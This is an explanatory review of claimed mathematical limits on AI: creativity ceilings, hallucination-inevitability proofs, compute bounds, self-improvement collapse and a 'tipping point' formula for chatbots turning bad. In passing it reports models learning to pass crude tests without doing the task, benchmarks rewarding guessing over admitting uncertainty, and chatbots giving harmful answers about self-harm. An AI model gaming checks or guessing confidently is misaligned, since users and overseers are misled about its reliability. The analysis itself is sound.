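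Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collected reactions, mostly from business people. Alesha Brown, who runs a publishing company, agreed that AI lacks the lived experience behind a book, but called this "an argument about agency and depth, not an ironclad mathematical proof". Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant, called the ceiling a math error and said that if creativity means connecting dots, "the entity with the most dots wins", which is no easier to measure.

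### What creativity tests have found

Researchers have compared people and models directly, though not on Cropley's scale. The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the similarity of all 45 pairs, subtracts that average from 1, and multiplies the result by 100, so an average similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80.

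GPT-4 scored higher than the average of 100,000 people. When a setting made it more likely to choose unlikely tokens, its mean score was higher than 72% of the human scores. But none of the tested models, which were released up to June 2025, beat the average of the more creative half of the people. This fits Cropley's view that the best people were ahead, but GPT-4 had already passed the press release's "average human" level.

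This test covers only half of the definition of creativity, because the words don't have to be useful. Ten words drawn at random from a dictionary would probably score well. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even for people, the assumed link between such tests and creativity is unproven. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 35 models and found that larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Increasing size alone may not improve scores much further, but this finding doesn't support a limit at any particular level of human skill.

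In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) came closer to measuring E and N separately. They asked people to write metaphors, some with AI-generated ideas and some without AI. Another 351 people, who didn't know whether AI had helped, rated how novel and surprising each metaphor was, and how apt and well explained it was. Writers who received AI ideas got higher creativity ratings overall, but they could choose what to do with the ideas, so this doesn't show how a model would have done alone.

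Other comparisons favor people. In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025) compared a poem of his own with one that GPT-5 wrote from the same prompt. Two expert poets, who didn't know which was which, found nuance in Holyoak's poem and bland platitudes in GPT-5's. Holyoak had worked on his poem on and off for three and a half months, while GPT-5 took a few seconds. A comparison of one poem from each can't establish a limit on AI creativity.

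Nautilus' *AI Art Is Human Art* describes a study of drawings in which visual artists scored highest for creativity, followed by the general public, then AI with human guidance, and AI without guidance far behind. Cropley's argument about words wouldn't explain this gap, because image generators usually refine a whole picture out of random noise instead of choosing one word after another.

### New mathematics in 2026

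Mathematics is a good test of the supposed trade-off because people can check whether a result is correct and whether anyone already knew it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

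By July, a counterexample found with Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Being unexpected doesn't make a counterexample less correct, so there is no trade-off between novelty and effectiveness here.

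Repeated attempts can also make a model likely to find an improbable answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand, and a checker can recognize a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. In a mailing-list discussion of Dolan's article, Dave Raggett suggested that creative thinking relies on criteria other than likelihood, and wondered whether one AI agent could use such criteria to guide another.

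A defender of the cap could reply that it applies only to a model working alone with simple sampling. This would save the formula, but it would mean giving up Cropley's larger claim in the press release that expert-level creativity would require a "new architecture", since Fable is still a language model.

Another reply is that solving problems isn't the highest kind of creativity. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts a conversation with a fellow researcher less than a week after news of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The researcher argued that AI still can't be creative, because no AI has independently posed a question as important as that one. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts. Asking great questions is a separate ability, and AI may well be weaker at it. But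 very few professional mathematicians have posed a question of that importance, so doing so can't be what distinguishes professionals from amateurs.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that AI agents already produce valuable, novel and surprising results, but doubts that they can achieve "transformational" creativity, which changes the rules of a field instead of working within them. It also acknowledges that testing for this may be impossible.

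### Different models, similar answers

There is better evidence for a different criticism, that models give too many similar answers. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, 70% of GPT-4's lists included the word "microscope", while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. A list with "microscope" in it may score very well, but a hundred users who ask for ideas will get much the same ones.

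Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that found the same pattern in models from different companies. A typical answer from one model was about as creative as the average person's, or more so, but the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore not add much variety. Wenger and Kenett caution in their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), that results on certain creativity tests don't prove that models are this uniform in general.

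Dong and Yakura also measured how varied the metaphors were as a group. AI-generated ideas raised individual writers' ratings but made the group of metaphors less varied. When people came up with their own metaphors and used AI only to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI. The researchers also asked models to simulate each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. The most diverse of these simulated groups reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI.

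The strength of the effect depends on the baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity among a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated prompts will obviously differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8.

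Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, so we can't tell from their data how much of the effect is specific to AI. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, and the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

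## Proofs that AI "cannot" do something

Cropley's ceiling of 0.25 fails because its symbols don't measure creativity. Other claims about what AI can't do rest on real theorems, but go wrong when people apply those theorems to chatbots. Web Directions' *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs* compares three such papers with the blog posts and headlines that followed, and finds that the coverage left out each theorem's conditions. The essay mostly blames the people who passed the results on, but the omission can begin in the papers themselves, as in the title "Hallucination is Inevitable".

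### Hallucination and the diagonal argument

People say that a language model "hallucinates" when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) sets out to prove that no model can avoid this, whatever its design or training data. Since nobody has an exact definition of truth in everyday language, the paper uses a "formal world" where a function f gives one correct answer to every possible string of text. The function is computable, meaning some program can work out every answer. A model hallucinates if it disagrees with f on at least one string, however many examples of f it has learned from.

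Their two main assumptions are that the model is a computable function that always gives an answer, and that it learns about f only from questions paired with correct answers. They allow any finite amount of training data and time.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century. First, list the models in rows and the questions in columns, with a separate row for each model at each stage of its training. Then go down the diagonal and make f's answer to each question differ from the answer there:

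| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| f | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on, however long the list is. Every model will be wrong infinitely often if f, which gives the correct answers, is changed slightly so that its answer to question 5 differs from those of models 0 to 5, its answer to question 6 differs from those of models 0 to 6, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question. This construction needs questions with more possible answers than yes and no.

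No real chatbot has a record like that, because f has nothing to do with history, medicine or any other subject people ask about. The proof constructs f from the models' own answers, purely to contradict them. It shows that for any such list of models there is some f that they get wrong, which may not be the f that users care about. Since f is computable, some program answers every question correctly, but it isn't on the list. The argument applies equally to other computer programs, and Web Directions points out that by this definition a pocket calculator also hallucinates.

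Xu and colleagues argue that their result also holds in the real world because the formal world is part of it. The limits they list weaken this conclusion considerably. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets further information about f from a database or other tools, and a model that refuses to answer never hallucinates. The result also doesn't account for errors on problems that a model is able to compute, which include many of the errors people complain about, such as invented references and wrong dates of birth.

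One journalist left out these limits and wrote that hallucinations "can't be stopped", as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many prompts, and prove a slightly stronger version. They then prove that the probability of an error can be made as close to zero as we like, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. Both results can be true because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny probability. Suppose a model answers every prompt of up to 10,000 words correctly and every longer prompt wrongly. It is wrong about infinitely many prompts, but if only one prompt in a million is longer than 10,000 words, it makes one error in a million answers.

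This second theorem isn't a forecast either, because it assumes nothing about the structure of language. In the worst case, the model can't infer one answer from another, so the training data has to contain nearly every prompt users are likely to type. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word strings. Suzuki and colleagues do show that the diagonal argument can't explain why a particular chatbot makes mistakes. They say we have to look at its data and algorithms to explain that.

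Some newer theoretical work is about how often a text generator must make errors, rather than whether it ever makes one. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that a generator can handle more collections of languages if a higher error rate is allowed, although some collections remain impossible at any error rate.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on computing time. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention compares every token with every other, which takes about N² × d operations. This count depends on the prompt's length, not its difficulty. They found that a small Llama model used exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem. With this model's 3,072 numbers per token, N² × d is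 under a million, so nearly all of those operations come from other parts of the network. The formula describes how the work grows for very long prompts.

The Sikkas' theorem states that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" in response. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. That theorem shows that a computer with substantially more time can solve some problems that no program can solve with less. The Sikkas infer that the model cannot carry out any task that needs more than about N² × d operations. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task.

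The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that hard problems exist, but someone still has to show that a given task is one of them. Two of the Sikkas' examples don't qualify. They say a model can't work out how many strings of k tokens can be made from a set of n tokens. The answer is nᵏ, so two tokens make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, strings of length ten. They also say a model can't multiply two large matrices, because the usual method takes n³ steps for matrices with n rows and columns. But a prompt containing both matrices has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, that is 400 million, while n³ is only one million. A model may still multiply the matrices wrongly, but this operation count gives no reason to expect it.

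A more general problem is that the limit applies to one token, and an answer can have thousands. Attention over a prompt of 100 tokens takes about 10,000 × d operations. If the model then writes 10,000 tokens of working, with each new token attending to all the earlier ones, attention takes a further 51 million × d operations, about 5,100 times as many.

Researchers have worked out what these extra steps, known as chain of thought, add in theory to transformers, the attention-based networks behind nearly all language models. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, transformers can decide exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time. A related result is that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer,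 can decide a problem in r steps, a transformer can decide it with a number of written steps proportional to r. Building on this, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that even a slight increase, from r steps to r¹·⁰¹, makes new problems solvable.

A task that takes n³ steps is therefore not impossible, but it may need around n³ tokens of working. For n = 100, that is about a million tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, such as 256,000 tokens. The positive theorems also prove only that a network with suitable parameters exists, not that training will find it. But there is experimental support from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), in which small transformers had to combine a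 series of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Writing out the intermediate results raised it sharply.

Running code makes a bigger difference. The Sikkas consider a salesperson who has to visit 20 cities, and ask whether an agent could verify that a proposed route is the shortest. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, but a method known since 1962 avoids checking each one. It builds the shortest route from shorter pieces, in roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. To check the proposed route, the model only has to write and run a short program that uses this method.

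The Sikkas limit their claim to individual models, and say that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". But they doubt that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, overcome the limit. They argue that each step is still bounded, which overlooks the number of steps, and that the allowance of tokens is too small for many complex tasks. The second point is often true, but it describes a practical limit, not a mathematical impossibility. According to Web Directions, many people reported the paper as proof of a "math ceiling" for AI agents, although agents are the systems most likely to write many steps and run code.

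### Self-improvement without outside data

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a series of models, each of which learns partly from text that the previous one wrote. Let P be the distribution of real data, Qₜ the distribution of text from model t, and αₜ the share of outside data in that round. The next model learns from the mixture

αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

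Zenil assumes that each new model tries to match the mixture as closely as possible, using a finite sample, and that αₜ shrinks toward zero. Two things then go wrong. Rare items drop out of the samples and never return, as in the example of the phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model's average output also drifts. If outside data makes up a tenth of every round, an error of 10 shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and after 20 rounds to about 1.2. With no outside data, nothing pulls the error back, and new random errors pile up. If they have a typical size of 1, the total is typically about 10 after 100 rounds. (This part of the argument assumes that the random errors don't get smaller, as they would if the samples grew.)

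Zenil's "outside data" includes not only human writing but also feedback from an environment, simulation results, and outputs that an external checker has validated. If αₜ stays above some fixed positive level, collapse doesn't follow, and Zenil says the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". Web Directions found a blog post titled "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" about the paper.

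Zenil's argument about the "singularity", a predicted runaway growth in machine intelligence, has a doubtful step, because a system can learn from the world without people. Zenil reasons that a self-improving system would become increasingly autonomous, so its share of outside signal would shrink to nothing. But an AI agent might write a program, run it, and learn from whether it passes a set of tests. Every test result comes from outside the model, even if no person is involved. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing board games against itself, also had an outside signal, because the rules of the game determined who won.

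An experiment by Zenil shows how much that signal matters. A program saw the first eight digits of a string of 0s and 1s and had to find the rule that produced the string. In each of 14 rounds, it added one more digit to its evidence. When the added digits were its own predictions, its final accuracy on later digits was 53.8%, hardly better than a coin toss. Accuracy was 99.0% when they were true digits from random positions, and 100% when they were true digits from positions the program chose. In all three cases, the program's rule fitted the digits it had accepted perfectly, so checking the rule against those digits would not have revealed the failure. The program searched a list of possible rules and was not a language model, but the comparison isolates the effect of outside checks well.

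Zenil's best reply is that good checkers are scarce. A proof checker or a set of rules works for mathematics and games, but no perfect checker exists for open-ended questions about language or the physical world. Another model used as the checker may decay too, and a model trained against a crude test may learn to pass it without doing the task. This real obstacle suggests that improvement will come faster where results are easy to check.

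### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

In the next argument, the misleading step is in the paper itself. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for any computer to keep up. Its abstract concludes that any AI systems people build in the near future are "at best decoys".

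Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the argument and disputes it. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) Human-like AI, on this account, is a program that learns from examples of situations and human behavior, and then chooses suitable behavior noticeably more often than chance. The proof goes roughly as follows:

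1. Take a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. We get strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and we have to say which.
2. Suppose a machine could efficiently learn human-like behavior from examples. Give it the labeled strings instead. If the program it produces predicts the labels better than chance, the first case holds, and if not, the second does.
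3. The machine would then solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such machine can exist.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step because a machine that can learn human behavior need not be able to learn arbitrary labels. Human behavior is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof requires only that a computer can generate the examples efficiently, so it also covers patterns scrambled by cryptography that no person would produce. If we replace human behavior with the labeled photographs in the ImageNet collection, the same proof shows that learning to classify them is intractable, but programs have done this successfully since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

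A defender of the proof could point out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, so some human behavior may be as hard to learn as those scrambled patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and a learner that sees the written steps has an easier task. He claims only that the proof doesn't rule out human-like AI, not that he has shown it to be possible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that the real examples are hard to learn from, and account for the design of the learning system, since some designs suit some kinds of data much better than others.

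### Errors that researchers can count

A mathematical theory of AI's failings can avoid these problems if its terms correspond to measurable things. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Their theory explains why such errors occur, which the diagonal argument can't do.

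It connects producing true statements to recognizing them. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Its answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time. Now use the same probabilities to judge whether a proposed date is right, accepting it only if its probability is above 1/364. This judge rejects every date. If half the test items are the true date and half are random wrong dates, it is mistaken half the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that

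error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of mistaken judgments) − (right answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and is zero in this example. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the actual error rate.

The theory also predicts a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Researchers can test this by counting the birthdays that appear once and measuring the model's error rate. The prediction assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which may no longer hold after later training. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for these "base models". A system that looked up a fixed set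 of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

To apply the theory, someone still has to decide which statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala avoided this by treating anything that could appear in the source documents as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 theory separates valid answers from errors, which is easy for birthdays but harder for a disputed historical event.

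Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove the problem. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. If developers adopted this scoring and their models kept guessing just as often, that would be evidence against the explanation.

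## A physics formula for when a chatbot's answers turn bad

Kalai and colleagues tried to explain how often a language model makes errors. Neil Johnson, a physics professor at George Washington University, and Frank Yingjie Huo, a doctoral student there, want to predict when an answer will go wrong. Their formula gives what they call a tipping point, where good output turns bad. Their exact algebra about one small part of a language model is correct, but they then extended the result to whole chatbots, which is much harder to justify.

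### The first formula

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) modeled a single attention head, a unit that carries out the attention step once. They simplified it so that it compares the tokens' own vectors directly, ignores word order and always picks the best-matching token. The model uses three vectors: P for a neutral prompt, G for good content and B for bad content. (Their later papers write B for good and D for bad.) Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would not change the algebra.

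Suppose the prompt is a single token and the head has already produced n good tokens. The latest token is G, so the head scores every token by its dot product with G, the multiply-and-add score from the first section. The prompt scores P·G and each good token scores G·G. After the softmax step, the head's output points in the direction of

e^(P·G) P + n e^(G·G) G

The head picks bad content once this vector has a larger dot product with B than with G. Solving for n gives the tipping point:

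n* = [P·(G − B) ÷ G·(B − G)] × e^(P·G − G·G)

The top of the fraction measures how strongly the prompt favors good content, and the bottom measures how strongly each good token favors bad content. Rounding n* up gives the number of good tokens before the first bad one.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, a paper from August, give an example with P = (0.383, −0.321), G = (0.820, 0) and B = (0.866, 0.500). (Each vector also has a third entry, which is zero.) The prompt favors good content by 0.314 − 0.171, or 0.143. Each good token favors bad content by 0.710 − 0.672, or about 0.038. The formula gives n* ≈ 2.65, so the head should produce three good tokens and then a bad one. Working through the steps confirms this:

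| Good tokens so far | Attention on the prompt | Lead of good over bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.143 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.037 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.009 |
| 3 | 19% | −0.004 |

Only the prompt favors good content, and its share of the attention shrinks as the answer grows. Attention spreads out in every long answer, so Johnson and Huo's description of the cause in the April paper, attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps", is incomplete. The head tips after a good start only if G·B is larger than G·G, meaning that good content matches bad content better than it matches itself. This is possible only if B is a longer vector than G, and here B has a length of 1 and G a length of 0.82. If all the vectors had the same length, an answer that started good would stay good.

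Johnson and Huo call the formula exact, and it is exact for this simplified head. They ran the head on a computer with other vectors and got the predicted n* of 10, but they point out that the two results must always agree. The run therefore checks the algebra and provides no evidence about chatbots. The count also changes with details such as dividing the scores by √d, which real models do, as in the full attention formula. Doing that in the August example raises n* from 2.65 to 3.08, so the head produces four good tokens instead of three.

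In the April paper, Johnson and Huo also conclude that being polite to a chatbot has a negligible effect on tipping. They assume that the vectors for words such as "please" are at right angles to those for the subject matter. P·G and P·B are then both zero for these polite words, so the words add nothing to the top of the fraction. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but they didn't check the assumption by measuring polite words in a real model. In the August paper, they use politeness as an example of content that is not at right angles to the rest, and adding it to the prompt produces two tipping points in a row.

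### Tokens as interacting spins

The August paper restates the model in terms of magnetism. A spin is an atom's magnetic direction, pictured as an arrow, and in a simple magnet two spins have less energy the more closely they align. Johnson and Huo treat each token's vector as a spin and the negative of a dot product as an energy. Softmax then has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature. The head's output corresponds to the average magnetization, and the next token is the one with the lowest energy relative to that output.

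These formulas match, but other features of a magnet don't carry over. Spins in a magnet turn in response to one another, while a token in this head only takes in information from itself and earlier tokens. Heat makes spins fluctuate at random, while attention weights are fixed shares in an average. Physicists also usually give spins a fixed length, and with vectors of equal length this model never tips from good to bad. The April paper reached essentially the same formula with dot products alone, so the derivation doesn't depend on the physics. Physicists have treated neural networks as spin systems since John Hopfield's work in the 1980s, but here the comparison needs to lead to a prediction that the algebra alone doesn't.

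In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) tested the spin picture, but not the tipping formula, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They wrote 20 prompts, each with a right and a wrong continuation, calculated how strongly each of the model's 144 heads favored the right one, and compared the results with the whole model's preference. The strongest correlation for any head was about −0.70, meaning that head tended to push against the model's final preference.

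They call this strong evidence for the spin picture, but they chose the best of 144 heads. With a significance threshold of 0.001, 144 unrelated heads would produce at least one significant result by chance about 13% of the time. When they switched this head off on one prompt, the model's preference barely changed, from −0.85 to −0.88, whereas switching off a head with a low correlation changed it to −1.72. Their calculation was also the ordinary attention calculation with physical names attached, so it would have given the same numbers without the spins.

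### From one head to a whole chatbot

The first formula omits a full chatbot's many layers, the many heads in each layer, the learned matrices that change the vectors before the heads compare them, information about word order, and the other calculations between the attention steps. It also omits the random sampling that chatbots usually use to choose tokens, and the further training that developers give them to avoid harmful answers.

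In April 2025, Johnson and Huo argued that a transition in one head would still occur inside a larger network and could spread, just as one falling person can drag a chain of others over a cliff. But other heads can outweigh it, as they did in Bhattacharjee and Lee's experiment. In August, Johnson and Huo argued that extra layers make some sets of vectors more likely to tip and others less likely, so the overall risk should be "very crudely similar". They also simulated ten layers and found that the good and bad vectors moved closer together, which could make tipping more likely.

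In February, Johnson and Huo took a more testable approach in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026). They replaced single-token vectors with vectors from the network's next-to-last layer, averaged over a whole piece of text. For a question about the Earth's shape, they defined "good" as the average vector of six phrases such as "The Earth is round" and "bad" as the average vector of six phrases such as "The Earth is flat". This gives both symbols an operational definition. However, the network has done nearly all of its computation by that layer, and the formula models only the last step. When they used vectors from the first layer, the predictions were wrong. Even a successful prediction from the later layer would not show that a single head causes the change.

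By July 2026, Huo and Johnson had derived a condition that covers any number of attention layers (*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*). They now say that the one-head model involves "massive over-simplifications" and treat it as a special case. To keep the condition solvable, they still leave out the learned matrices and the calculations between attention steps. GPT-2 still ended up repeating itself when they removed those calculations, so attention alone can cause at least that kind of failure.

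Their argument about random sampling is good. Small models turn to bad content even when the software always takes the most probable token, so randomness can't be the only cause. Their argument about further training is weaker. The February paper accepts that training could move good and bad content so far apart that tipping never happens, but adds that training can't remove the competition between dot products. Every attention-based model has that competition, including one that never gives a harmful answer, so it doesn't tell us which models will tip.

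### What the 2026 tests found

Most of the tests come from the February paper and from *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), which followed in May. "Fusion-fission" refers to how the tokens' vectors cluster and separate again as they pass through the layers.

| Test | Material | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate or delayed turn (February) | 6 models × 3 prompts | 16 of 18 correct | 13 of 18 for always answering "immediate" |
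| Same test, one more model (May) | 7 models × 3 prompts | 19 of 21 correct | A coin toss |
| Growth of the lead of bad over good across layers (May) | Pythia-12B, 3 contested prompts | 327 to 405 times | 25 times for one factual prompt |
| One simulated layer (May) | 50 sets of random weights | First bad token at step 5 in 40 runs | Formula gives step 4 |
| Random sampling (May) | Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-70B, a flat-Earth prompt each | Output shifts between frozen, irregular and noisy patterns | None |
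| Commercial chatbots (May) | Published studies of 1,200 and 720 answers | Qualitative resemblance | None |
| Chat logs (May) | 207,443 chatbot messages, 19 users | Earlier bad content predicts more (odds ratio 4.7) | Conversation length (odds ratio 1.04) |
| Attention between tokens switched off, one layer at a time (July) | GPT-2, 360 prompts | Repetition changes most in layers with widely spread attention | Unmodified GPT-2 |

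The immediate-or-delayed test comes closest to testing the formula. Its three prompts ask whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In February the formula got 16 of 18 cases right, while always answering "immediate" would have got 13, or 72%. A method that is right 72% of the time would score 16 or more by luck about 9% of the time. Johnson and Huo also give a score of 15 out of 16, or 94%, after leaving out two borderline cases. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), a version in the journal PNAS Nexus, also gives 94% for clear cases in six models. The May paper compares its score of 19 out of 21 only with a coin toss. If the original 18 cases came out the same way, always answering "immediate" would have scored between 13 and 16 out of 21.

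Their definition of success is a bigger problem. They let the model write one token and predict an immediate turn if the vector of the lengthened text matches the bad phrases at least as well as the good ones. They then let the model continue and record the turn at the first token where the vector passes the same test. A prediction of "immediate" can't fail, because the prediction and the outcome both depend on the same comparison after one token. If the February baseline was scored in the same way, 13 of the 18 cases were immediate and automatically correct, and the formula got three of the other five right.

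A separate check avoids this circularity. Johnson and Huo had Claude label 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and their own labels agreed with Claude's. The labels matched the vector-based result in 16 of 18 cases, which is fair evidence that the vectors reflect meaning. Both mismatches involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", whose vector is close to that of "The Earth is flat". However, "bad" included off-topic and garbled sentences, which small old models often produce, so many of the shifts from good to bad may have had little to do with danger.

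None of these scores tests the exact count that the April formula was supposed to give. Whether a turn is immediate or delayed depends mainly on whether the text's vector is closer to the good or the bad phrases. A researcher could make that comparison without the exponential term, the spins or the theory of a single head. The result also depends on which phrases are chosen. When Johnson and Huo repeatedly resampled their six phrases, the range of results for many combinations of model and prompt included both directions.

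The other tests provide less evidence about the formula. The growth was 405-fold partly because the starting value was close to zero. The simulated layer used the toy example's vectors, with weights only slightly different from the simple ones, so it shows that small changes don't matter much, but not that a trained network behaves the same way. Outsiders can't read the internal vectors of commercial chatbots, so Johnson and Huo couldn't calculate n* for them. They instead matched the formula to general patterns, such as ChatGPT-4o giving harmful answers to 44% of prompts about self-harm and 66% of those about eating disorders, but almost any theory would allow the rate to vary by subject.

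The chat logs are those Moore and colleagues used to study delusional spirals. Johnson and Huo found that the share of earlier content that was bad predicted the chatbot's next message better than the user's latest message did, and that length made no significant difference. They argue that no competing account predicts this ordering. But the same ordering could appear without any tipping mechanism. If 5% of the messages are bad in some conversations and 40% in others, the share so far is a much better guide than a single message to which kind of conversation it is. They also say the result confirms a prediction in a paper posted in April 2025, but the main text of that paper covers a single response and makes no prediction about long conversations.

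No independent group appears to have tested the tipping formula itself. A better test would use recent, safety-trained chatbots with open weights and hundreds of prompts, including many that get good answers. Researchers would predict how many good sentences come before the first bad one, have people judge the sentences, and compare the formula with the simpler method of checking which phrases the text's vector is closer to.

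### How the claim changed in the press

In their April 2025 abstract, Johnson and Huo limited their "exact formula" to language models' "most basic level". George Washington University's tip sheet for journalists, *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), left out that limit and the word "exact", and described a formula "to pinpoint the moment" when tipping occurs. ScienceBlog's *Physics Breakthrough Reveals Why AI Systems Can Suddenly Turn On You* also left out the limit, but described a formula that "predicts exactly when" systems like ChatGPT will turn harmful. Hunter's *The physics of AI hallucination* (2025) described the formula as predicting "the exact moment" of a change from accuracy to fabrication, but also quoted Johnson's caution that it doesn't explain everything about these models.

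The meaning of "bad" also changed. The August 2025 paper was about hallucinations. When the journal Patterns published Johnson and Huo's work in October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reported their explanation that a bad answer can be accurate but dangerous. The formula works with either meaning because B can stand for anything, but evidence about one kind of bad answer doesn't automatically apply to another.

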